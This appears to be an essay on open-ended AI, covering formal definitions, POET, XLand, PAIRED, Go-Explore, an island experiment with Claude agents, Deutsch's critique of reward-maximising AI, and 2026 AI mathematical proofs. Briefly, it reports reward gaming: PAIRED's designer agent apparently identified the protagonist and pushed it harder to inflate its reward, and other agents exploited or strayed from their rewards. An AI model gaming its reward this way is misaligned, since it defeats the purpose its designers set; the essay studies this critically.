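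*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a system as open-ended for an observer if the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable to that observer. The artifacts could be pictures, scientific papers or policies. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer tries to predict a later one, artifact T, and ℓ(t, T) is the error of that prediction.

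- **Novel:** for every t and every T > t, there is a later artifact T′ > T for which the expected value of ℓ(t, T′) is greater than that of ℓ(t, T). However far ahead the observer looks, something less predictable comes later.
- **Learnable:** for every T and all t < t′ < T, the expected value of ℓ(t′, T) is less than that of ℓ(t, T). Seeing more of the sequence always makes a given later artifact easier to predict.

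Hughes and colleagues give the example of a student who reads another laboratory's papers. Suppose the student's expected error in predicting a later paper is the number of papers after the last one read, up to and including the one being predicted.

| Papers read | Error on paper 4 | Error on paper 5 | Error on paper 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The errors grow from left to right, so the work is novel, and shrink from top to bottom, so it is learnable. If both patterns continue forever, the laboratory is open-ended for this student. A television showing random static is not open-ended, because once the observer has learned the odds, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary new channels, it may remain surprising, but it is not learnable, because what the observer has learned about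 old channels does not help predict the next one.

This definition allows a system to have a goal, so Hughes and colleagues can classify AlphaGo as open-ended even though it trained to win under fixed rules. The artifacts are its successive policies. They were novel to expert players because they won with moves that professionals would rarely have made. Hughes and colleagues consider them learnable because people could improve by studying them, and they cite Shin and colleagues' work on professional Go. They also classify self-play agents for chess, StarCraft II, Stratego and Diplomacy as open-ended, but call such systems narrow because self-play in a game cannot by itself discover new science.

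The evidence fits the definition only loosely. Shin and colleagues measured the quality of professionals' moves, but the definition depends on whether people who had studied AlphaGo's earlier policies could better predict its later ones. A player might learn to play better without getting better at predicting AlphaGo's policies.

Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer. An observer who already knew the perfect strategy for Go would never find AlphaGo's policies novel, and an average amateur would at some point stop learning from them. The definition doesn't require a system to explore everything, so KataGo's weakness against ring-shaped groups doesn't disqualify it. Hughes and colleagues also allow for systems that are open-ended only up to some time limit, which matters for systems that generate their own challenges.

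### Systems that make their own challenges

Self-play gives an agent an opponent that improves with it, but the game stays the same. POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, changes the environment. It trains simulated two-legged walkers, each on its own obstacle course, and makes new courses by slightly altering old ones. It keeps new courses that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers.

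POET also sometimes tries walkers on each other's courses. It may replace a walker that has stopped improving with one that learned something useful on another course. Hughes and colleagues report that walkers trained this way solved courses that walkers trained directly on them could not. This is called the stepping-stone effect, in which a skill learned on one course can be what another requires, even though nobody planned the sequence. But POET can only vary features that its designers included, such as gaps and rough ground, so it runs out of new challenges once a walker can cross every possible course.

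DeepMind's XLand is a much larger set of challenges, built from three-dimensional worlds and the games an agent can play in them. The version used to train an agent called AdA had 25 billion possible tasks, and training favoured those the agent could learn most from. AdA gradually learned to handle tasks it had not trained on. However, its new abilities began to level off after about a month, so Hughes and colleagues classify AdA as open-ended for about a month. A larger network and a larger set of tasks each helped AdA generalise more widely, which suggests that network size and the number of tasks had both limited it.

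An agent that sets challenges has to have some reason to set good ones, and that reason can also be exploited. In PAIRED, a method from 2020, one agent designs levels for two players, the protagonist and the antagonist, and receives

designer's reward = antagonist's return − protagonist's return

The designer gets no reward for an impossible level, because both players fail, so it has to find levels that one player can solve and the other cannot yet. According to Dharna and colleagues, this incentive failed when the designer could apply forces to a simulated robot while it moved. The designer appeared to detect which player was controlling the robot, and it pushed the protagonist harder while making the task easier for the antagonist. This raised the designer's reward without teaching the protagonist anything. The researchers did not fully establish how the designer distinguished between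 the players.

Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues described in 2021, keeps the environment fixed and changes where exploration begins. They tested it on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an explorer crosses rooms full of traps and has to do a lot before scoring any points. An agent that explores at random usually dies on the way back to the furthest place it has reached. Suppose the route has ten traps, and an exploring agent survives each one half the time. If it starts from the beginning each time, it gets past all ten once in 1,024 attempts on average. If it could save its position after each trap, it would need about two attempts per trap, or 20 in all.

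Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached. It picks one, returns there without exploring on the way, explores from that point and adds any new places to the archive. In its simplest form, it returns by restoring a saved state of the game. A later stage of training produces a policy that can follow the best routes without saved states. Go-Explore shrinks and simplifies the screen so that similar images count as the same place, which makes it less likely to treat every frame of an animation as a new place.

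Each of these systems leaves some choices to the program and others to its designers.

| System | What the program varies | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | The robots' controllers | The maze and the measure of behaviour |
| POET | The walkers and their courses | The kinds of obstacle, the reward for walking, and the test for new courses |
| XLand | The order and choice of tasks | The set of possible tasks, the size of the agent, and the rule for choosing tasks |
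| Go-Explore | The starting points for exploration | The game, its score, and the way of grouping screens |

Each of them has an objective, in the sense of a number that the program tries to raise. Novelty search selects the highest scorers, just as search with the closeness reward does. But its target changes, because a behaviour that scores highly at first scores less once others have copied it.

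### Thirty hours on an island

In October 2026, researchers at MIT reported an experiment with no score during the run. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 agents, each alone, on a simulated island for 30 hours. Each agent, named Eko, was the coding assistant Claude Code, running the language model Claude Opus 4.7, with a simulated body and files for its notes. It received text descriptions of its surroundings and could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw objects. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Every hour the researchers restored the island and cleared the conversation, but the agent kept its notes. Cloos told Wright (2026, *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island*) that the team wanted as few constraints as possible to see what the agents would do.

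The agents climbed, built towers, drew patterns with cubes and invented versions of basketball and bowling. Eight of them reached the Spire, the island's highest point. One agent spent 25 consecutive hours drawing figures on the ground. It read through a list of the shapes it had already made, then chose a shape that wasn't on the list, similar to the way novelty search uses its archive.

Some agents also ran experiments. One noticed that a block flew much higher when thrown during a jump, and suspected that the block took on the agent's own speed. To test this, it threw the block on the way down, expecting it to rise less high than from the ground. The block reached 8.07 units, against 8.77 for the same throw from the ground. Other conclusions were wrong. An agent decided that the ring flew further than other objects because of its aerodynamic shape, but the simulation has no aerodynamics.

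The researchers then gave these agents four tasks, with an hour for each, and compared them with 13 identical agents that had never been on the island.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build many towers of five blocks | 8 of 13 built more than two; the most was 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the most was 6 |
| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
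| Throw a block onto the Spire from the ground | 3 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar heights | Similar heights |

The language model's weights never changed, so anything the agents learned had to be in their notes. Cloos and colleagues confirmed this by editing the notes. The island started with enough blocks for only two towers, but throwing the rock hard produced more. When they deleted every mention of this trick from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other tasks stayed the same. Another agent had written that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them, and it improved when this false belief was deleted. A third had recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and it never got onto a raised platform.

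These tests are good evidence that the agents acquired useful knowledge. They don't show that free exploration teaches more than assigned practice, because the comparison group had no practice. Testing that would have required a group that spent 30 hours on tasks chosen by the researchers.

Six agents discovered the mid-jump throw, which the researchers did not know their simulator allowed. DQN's discovery of the tunnel in Breakout was likewise new to the people who ran that experiment. The throw was a rule in the program, not an unforeseen result of its physics. According to a footnote, another AI tool, Codex, had added it while writing the island's code.

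The agents had no assigned goal, but their instructions described them as curious and easily bored, and whenever they stopped, they received an automatic message to continue doing whatever they wanted. Without hourly resets, they became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without the character description and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. However, these agents' notes template still included instructions to record techniques and to write down what would confirm or refute each hypothesis, which could prompt an agent to run experiments.

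The language model's earlier training also affected what the agents did. The model had learned about bowling and constellations from human writing, and its developers had used rewards to shape its behaviour. Agents based on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 had the same island and the same description of a curious character, but did far fewer kinds of things. Only one of the five GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower. Much of the variety therefore came from the underlying model and its software, so an earlier objective may still have influenced the agents even though the island had no score.

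It is also unclear whether the activity was open-ended by Hughes and colleagues' definition. In the second half of its run, one of the most inventive agents made a different ground pattern every hour from the same few objects. A new pattern is not necessarily harder to predict than the last one, and the researchers did not measure whether these were. They counted kinds of activity from a fixed list, which limits how much novelty the count can show. According to Begeek's *Des agents IA découvrent seuls des stratégies* (2026), Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was impressed by the study but thought it lacked evidence about the cognition behind the behaviour.

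## Can maximising a fixed score produce open-ended discovery?

Unlike AlphaGo, which could only try to win at Go, the agents on the island could decide what to do next. The physicist David Deutsch thinks this difference matters more than any strategy a program like AlphaGo finds. In his essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he argues in four steps that score-maximising programs do not lead towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a program that can create explanations as people do.

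1. A game program looks for ways to reach a goal that it cannot change.
2. Designers improve it by narrowing its attention to whatever serves that goal.
3. Creating explanations has no predetermined objective, because thinkers make their objectives and revise them along the way.
4. A program that gets better at maximising a score therefore gets no closer to creating explanations.

Siskin, in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, sums up a talk by Deutsch in similar terms: "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI."

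Deutsch's main example is chess. A chess program searches possible continuations for one that ends in checkmate or, failing that, a draw. A person can learn to do this too, but might also decide halfway through to play the most interesting continuation, or to invent a different game. The program cannot do either, because its designers left out everything that doesn't help it win.

However, only the final goal is fixed, and an agent can form and revise many intermediate aims while pursuing it. AlphaGo Zero, for example, took up joseki (standard corner sequences in Go) that it later dropped. Deutsch's description also fits language models less well than chess programs. A language model gets a new goal with each request, and will write the rules of a new game if asked. But someone still has to make the request, and the model did not choose the rewards that trained it.

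Chess programs improved partly by examining more positions. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, attributes Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov to searching far deeper than any human could, which faster computers made possible. Deutsch therefore overstates when he claims that every improvement came from confining the programs' attention more narrowly to promising continuations. Even a program that ignores most legal moves can consider more of them than an expert does. In a Go position with 250 legal moves, a professional might consider five and a program ten, including six that the professional would dismiss. AlphaGo found move 37 through a search of this kind.

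Deutsch recognises that nobody can think without ignoring most ideas, and he describes the quest for understanding as a search through a space too large to cover completely. But he objects to closing off parts of that space permanently. He also predicts that people whose creativity is forced into a single channel become worse at dealing with unforeseen difficulties. Having a single goal can't fully explain KataGo's losses to the ring attack, though they look like an example of this, because a human amateur who also wants only to win can see the ring.

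Most of the argument depends on the claim that creating explanations has no predetermined objective. Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that we have no criterion for recognising a true theory. If so, nobody can score a half-finished explanation by its distance from the truth. In Sana's 2025 podcast episode *David Deutsch*, Deutsch contrasts adding 357 and 753, which has a well-defined objective, with gardening, where people work out what the garden should be while they are working on it.

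A defender of fixed objectives could reply that the gardener's changing plans all serve one objective, such as enjoying the garden. An objective this general fits any change of plan, so it hardly predicts what the gardener will do. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) similarly objects that defining intelligence as maximising an internal reward can explain behaviour afterwards but is hard to test. To train an agent to garden, a designer would need a number that a computer can calculate, and agents exploit such numbers, as the Pokémon agent did when it stood watching the flowers.

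Even if Deutsch is right about all of this, his conclusion also depends on the assumption that a process with a fixed objective cannot produce a thinker that has no fixed objective. Natural selection is a reason to doubt that assumption.

### The precedent of natural selection

Natural selection works roughly as if it were maximising a score, the number of surviving descendants. Yet it has produced people who pursue other goals, such as keeping a vow of celibacy or spending their lives studying prime numbers. Deutsch himself calls the evolution of our ancestors the only known case of thought starting in the universe.

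Deutsch thinks creativity evolved because it helped people copy one another. To copy someone lighting a fire, a learner has to guess why that person cuts a groove in the wood and gathers dry kindling, and guessing at purposes takes creativity. For hundreds of thousands of years people used this ability for almost nothing else, and their technology hardly changed. Much later, they used it to develop science. If he is right, selection for a narrow task produced a general ability as a side effect, and it is hard to see why training on a reward could never do the same.

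Deutsch opposes trying to evolve thinkers in a simulated world because we don't know how to do it without causing vast suffering or how to keep their society from becoming as static as early human societies. These are good reasons for caution, but they don't show that the attempt would fail.

The analogy with evolution has two weaknesses. First, the traits that help an organism reproduce depend on other species, which are also evolving, so the number of descendants is not a fixed score in the way that checkmate is a fixed goal. In self-play, only the opponent changes. Second, we can infer little from evolution's success on Earth about how likely it was to succeed, because any creatures able to discuss the question would live on a planet where it had succeeded, even if it failed on nearly every other.

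Natural selection did not produce creatures that try to maximise their descendants, as the use of contraception shows. Human evolution suggests that a process with a fixed score can produce an open-ended thinker, but that the thinker may have aims other than raising that score. On a smaller scale, CoinRun agents similarly ran past the coin they had been rewarded for reaching.

### Whether reward is enough

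In "Reward is enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. For example, a squirrel that seeks only food still has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and keep them from rivals. They argued that an agent that continually adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward should therefore acquire whatever abilities its environment repeatedly demands, which in the human world would include language and social intelligence. On this view, AlphaGo never learned to invent games because winning at Go does not require it.

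In *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, Alexander objects that the paper argues for one ability at a time, and that such a list can never be complete. He suggests that designing learning agents is a missing ability. If an agent earned a reward for every agent it designed, it would produce simple ones as fast as possible. If it earned a reward for another task that seemed to require designing an agent, it might find a way to do the task without one. The reward therefore has to measure how good the new agents are.

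Developers can reward an agent for designing better agents by testing each new agent on a set of tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects current methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", and he includes improving AI in that category. But an agent rewarded this way learns to design for the tasks in the test, and someone has to choose those tasks.

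Other critics reject the form of the reward. *Reward is not enough* (2022) cites Amartya Sen's criticism of economists who define rational behaviour as always acting in self-interest. This objection is weaker for artificial agents, because a designer can make their reward depend on someone else's welfare. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) objects to using a single number, because intelligent beings have to balance conflicting objectives, and recommends giving agents a separate reward for each objective.

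Suppose a boat can take a fast route, worth 8 points with 3 units of damage, or a slow route, worth 5 points with no damage. If each unit of damage subtracts half a point, the fast route is better, by 6.5 to 5. If the owner later decides that each unit should subtract 2 points, the slow route is better, by 5 to 2. An agent with separate estimates for points and damage can switch routes immediately, while one that learned only the totals has to learn again. Separate rewards make an agent more adaptable, but the owner still chooses its goals.

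In "The Era of Experience" (2025), Silver and Sutton propose rewards that can change. They argue that AI trained on human writing is limited by what humans know. A model trained only on what people believed a thousand years ago, for example, would explain the physical world in terms of those beliefs. They conclude that agents should learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions, with rewards based on measurements of the world. For someone who wants to get fitter, a neural network could combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps into a reward, then change the combination in response to the user's feedback.

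Such a reward can change as the user finds out what they want, much as the gardener's plan does. This flexibility answers part of Deutsch's complaint, but the user's judgement still drives the revisions, and Deutsch thinks a creative program has to choose its ideas by its own methods, criteria and objectives.

### Goals that no simple reward expresses

"Reward is enough" is a claim about abilities, while Sutton's older reward hypothesis is about goals. It states that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. Whether this is true depends partly on what the reward can be based on. Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action, not on what happened earlier.

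A very small task is enough to defeat a Markov reward. An agent walks through two rooms and presses a left or right button in each. The designers want it to press different buttons in the two rooms, and don't mind which comes first. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for left and right in the first room, and L₂ and R₂ the rewards in the second, after any discounting. The four possible totals are

acceptable: L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂

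unacceptable: L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂

The two acceptable totals add up to L₁ + R₁ + L₂ + R₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones. So the designers cannot choose numbers that make both acceptable totals higher than both unacceptable ones. The task would be easy if the second reward could depend on the first press, because the designers could then give a point for pressing a different button. It would also be easy if the agent could see its first choice when it reached the second room.

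*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that each of three ways of specifying a task includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. It also gives efficient procedures that find a suitable reward or show that none exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) considers tasks with several objectives, tasks that depend on attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. An instruction to always stay able to return to the start is modal, because the agent can obey it without ever going back.

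Allowing rewards to depend on history removes some of these limits but not all. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling and colleagues, 2022) works out the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without confirming or refuting it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that these conditions exclude goals with incomparable outcomes, where someone neither prefers one outcome to another nor finds them equally good. The conditions also exclude incommensurable goals, where no amount of one good makes up for a loss of another.

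Suppose a designer wants a robot never to risk a life to collect coins. If each coin adds 1 point and each death subtracts a million, the robot will accept any risk below one in a million for a single coin. A larger penalty lowers the acceptable risk but never brings it to zero. The designer can forbid risky actions separately, but then the reward no longer expresses the whole goal.

These results support Deutsch's view that not all human purposes can be expressed as a score. Someone who cannot rank a career in music against one in medicine, and tries both to find out, may not have the kind of preferences that the hypothesis requires. But the theorems concern which goals a reward can express, and training can produce agents whose aims differ from the reward, so the theorems don't settle whether training on a simple reward could produce an agent like this person.

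### Solving quantum gravity and explaining why

Deutsch's opinion of language models has not changed much since his essay. In his 2025 conversation with Sana, he said that they had perhaps doubled his writing speed, but that their direction was "almost the opposite" of the one that leads to AGI. He was waiting for a theory of what general intelligence is as the sign of progress, and did not expect to find that sign in a machine's behaviour.

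In September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the physicist David Deutsch about a possible future model called GPT-8. Altman asked whether it would be an AGI if it worked out a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists have sought for about a century, and could explain its thinking. "I think it would, yes," Deutsch replied, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

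Altman's model would also be able to say why it had picked that problem, and this story mattered to Deutsch as well as the solution. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch says that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", and compares this to science, which begins when someone sees a problem. But that December he told Angus Colwell (2025), in the Spectator profile *David Deutsch*, that AGI was nowhere near and that existing language models were not the way to achieve it.

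Deutsch's answer to Altman can be reconciled with his essay. The essay recommends giving up the technique of defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it, but it also allows that we would recognise an AGI if we saw one, and recognising success is different from training for it. If developers rewarded a model for telling convincing stories about why it chose its problems, it could learn to tell such stories whether or not they were true. Checking a story would require a record of the problems the model had considered and abandoned.

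### A game as deep as Go

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a more specific test that divides creativity into interpolation, extrapolation and invention. A program interpolates when it produces something between the examples it has seen, such as another picture of a cat. It extrapolates when it goes beyond them, as AlphaGo did with move 37. Dharna and colleagues describe a debate about whether trained models can do more than interpolate.

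In March 2026, Hassabis wrote that a truly creative system would have to invent a game "as deep and elegant, and as worthy of study as Go". He made a similar point about science in an interview with Kantrowitz at Davos that year, *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*. He said that coming up with a breakthrough conjecture is much harder than solving one, and that AI systems at the time were nowhere near coming up with one.

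Cameron Browne's program Ludi invented the board game Yavalath, which went on sale in 2009. Two players take turns placing pieces on a hexagonal board. A player wins by making a line of four, but loses by making a line of three first.

These two rules produce a clever tactic, in which a player wins by forcing the opponent to make a losing move. Suppose White holds the first, second and fourth spaces of a line, and so threatens to complete a line of four. Black has to block the third space, and loses if the piece placed there also completes a line of three black pieces in another direction.

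Ludi found the game by maximising a score. It combined rules from existing games, played each new game against itself, and rated the results with 57 measures, including how often games ended in a draw, how long they lasted, and whether a player who was behind could recover. Of the 1,389 new games it produced, 19 passed its basic tests.

Browne chose the measures, and people's ratings of existing games helped to set their weights. Ludi's score therefore favoured qualities that players already valued, and a game that was good in an entirely new way might have scored badly. But Browne did not specify the tactic of forcing an opponent into a block that loses the game. It followed from a pair of rules that happened to score well. Yavalath shows that a fixed score can lead to a new game, but it does not meet Hassabis's standard because it has nothing like Go's record of depth.

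A designer could try to reward depth directly by counting how many levels of skill a game has, with players at each level beating those one level below in, say, three games out of four. Go would have many levels, and noughts and crosses would have very few. But a game in which players memorised longer and longer lists of arbitrary codes could also have many levels, and nobody would call it elegant. Rejecting such a game takes a judgement that the formula does not contain. Human inventors also rely on standards they learned from others, but they can revise those standards while inventing a game.

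### Famous problems in mathematics

Mathematics is a harder test of Deutsch's argument than board games, because he thinks people create mathematical knowledge in the same way as any other kind. He told Naval that only the subject matter differs.

FunSearch, DeepMind's program-writing system, made a discovery in 2023 by maximising a simple score. It worked on cap sets, which are sets of points with no three in a line. Each coordinate of a point is 0, 1 or 2, and lines may wrap round the edges of the grid. In two dimensions there are nine points, and the largest cap set has four. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and the largest known cap set had 496 until FunSearch found one with 512.

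Researchers wrote a program that built a set of points by adding one at a time and skipping any that would complete a line. A language model repeatedly rewrote the part that decided which points to try first. Each version's score was the size of the set it produced, so the setup resembled a game with a single fixed goal. The researchers could also learn from the output because it was a readable program. In a related problem, they noticed an unexpected symmetry in one of the programs and used it to narrow the next search, which found better solutions.

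In 2026, AI settled much more famous problems. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another. In September, OpenAI released a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which sets a tight limit on how much the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. Riemann proposed it in 1859, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field.

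The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Proof checking is an unusually good test, since a proof either passes or fails. A checker can still pass a proof of the wrong statement, so people have to check that the formal statement expresses the question they meant to ask. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), reviewers used separately written tools to compare the conclusion with a vetted version of the hypothesis, and several checking programs accepted the proof.

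These results leave little doubt that AI can solve extremely hard problems once someone has stated them. They are weaker evidence about training on a reward, because the models had also learned from a huge amount of human mathematics. But each problem had a fixed goal, and the models still found answers that mathematicians had failed to find for decades or longer.

### New concepts along the way

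Solving a hard problem sometimes requires a new concept, which can be more valuable than the answer. According to Zador, the mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics, or a connection between previously unconnected areas.

The recent proofs seem to have connected existing ideas in new ways. In October, OpenAI announced 377 results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof combined well-known ideas in ways nobody had noticed, and that mathematicians were surprised it needed no new concepts. Zador writes that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof of the full hypothesis also needed no new kind of mathematics.

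Finding such a connection is a real discovery, and human mathematicians win prizes for it. It also fits Deutsch's description of a search for means to a fixed end. However, in the statement that Borretti (2026) quotes in *Re*, Alpöge says he had the two of them working on combining two quite different ideas, one of them "already new and shocking", in a simplified setting. He says he then guided the work to a similar situation in the real problem, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He does not make clear who had the new idea.

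Nobody can yet say how much new thinking the proof contains, because it consists of 17 million lines of Lean code that no human has read in full. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that something is a proof only if people can share it and gain understanding from it. The Lean check settles whether the hypothesis is true, regardless of their definition. But they are right that a correct derivation need not be an explanation, and Deutsch's argument is about explanations.

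Mathematicians can test whether the proof contains new concepts much as Schut and colleagues tested AlphaZero, by seeing whether people who study the proof do better on new problems. Ideas that help them solve unrelated problems are more than steps in one long calculation. Tao calls part of this work canonicalisation, in which a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof".

### Choosing the question

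People chose the most famous of these problems. Another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Alpöge, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Alpöge had planned to work on the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that Alpöge's guidance over several months was essential and that current AI could not have found the proof alone. Nobody has tested this claim by giving the same model the problem without Alpöge.

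AI systems can choose smaller questions on the way to an assigned one. In August, Anthropic set a team of Claude agents to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. People only wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities. Over eleven days, the agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's statements and proved them. But mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so a route to the goal was already known.

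In another case, Claude found something other than what it was asked for. Before the Riemann hypothesis was resolved, Anthropic told an internal version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model failed to prove the hypothesis but improved the best known lower bound in a closely related question from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic calls this an "unintended byproduct" of the request and says that Claude volunteered to write it up as a paper. The model had recognised that the result was valuable even though it did not achieve the assigned goal. But mathematicians had already asked the related question, and a higher lower bound is plainly an improvement.

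In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) disputes a colleague's argument that AI cannot be creative because no AI has come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. He replies that AI could hardly have passed this test yet, because a question takes years to become famous and the best models have been able to do independent mathematical research for less than a year. This is a good reply, but it also means that we have no evidence that AI can pose such questions.

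A fairer test would be to collect new questions from AI systems and mathematicians, hide who wrote them, and see several years later which had led to interesting work. Developers might also train a model to pose questions by rewarding those that experts rate highly, but they would face Ludi's problem, because the reward would favour questions that experts already know how to appreciate. Riemann himself did not treat his hypothesis as a great problem. After a few brief attempts to prove it in 1859, he set it aside because he did not need it for his immediate objective.
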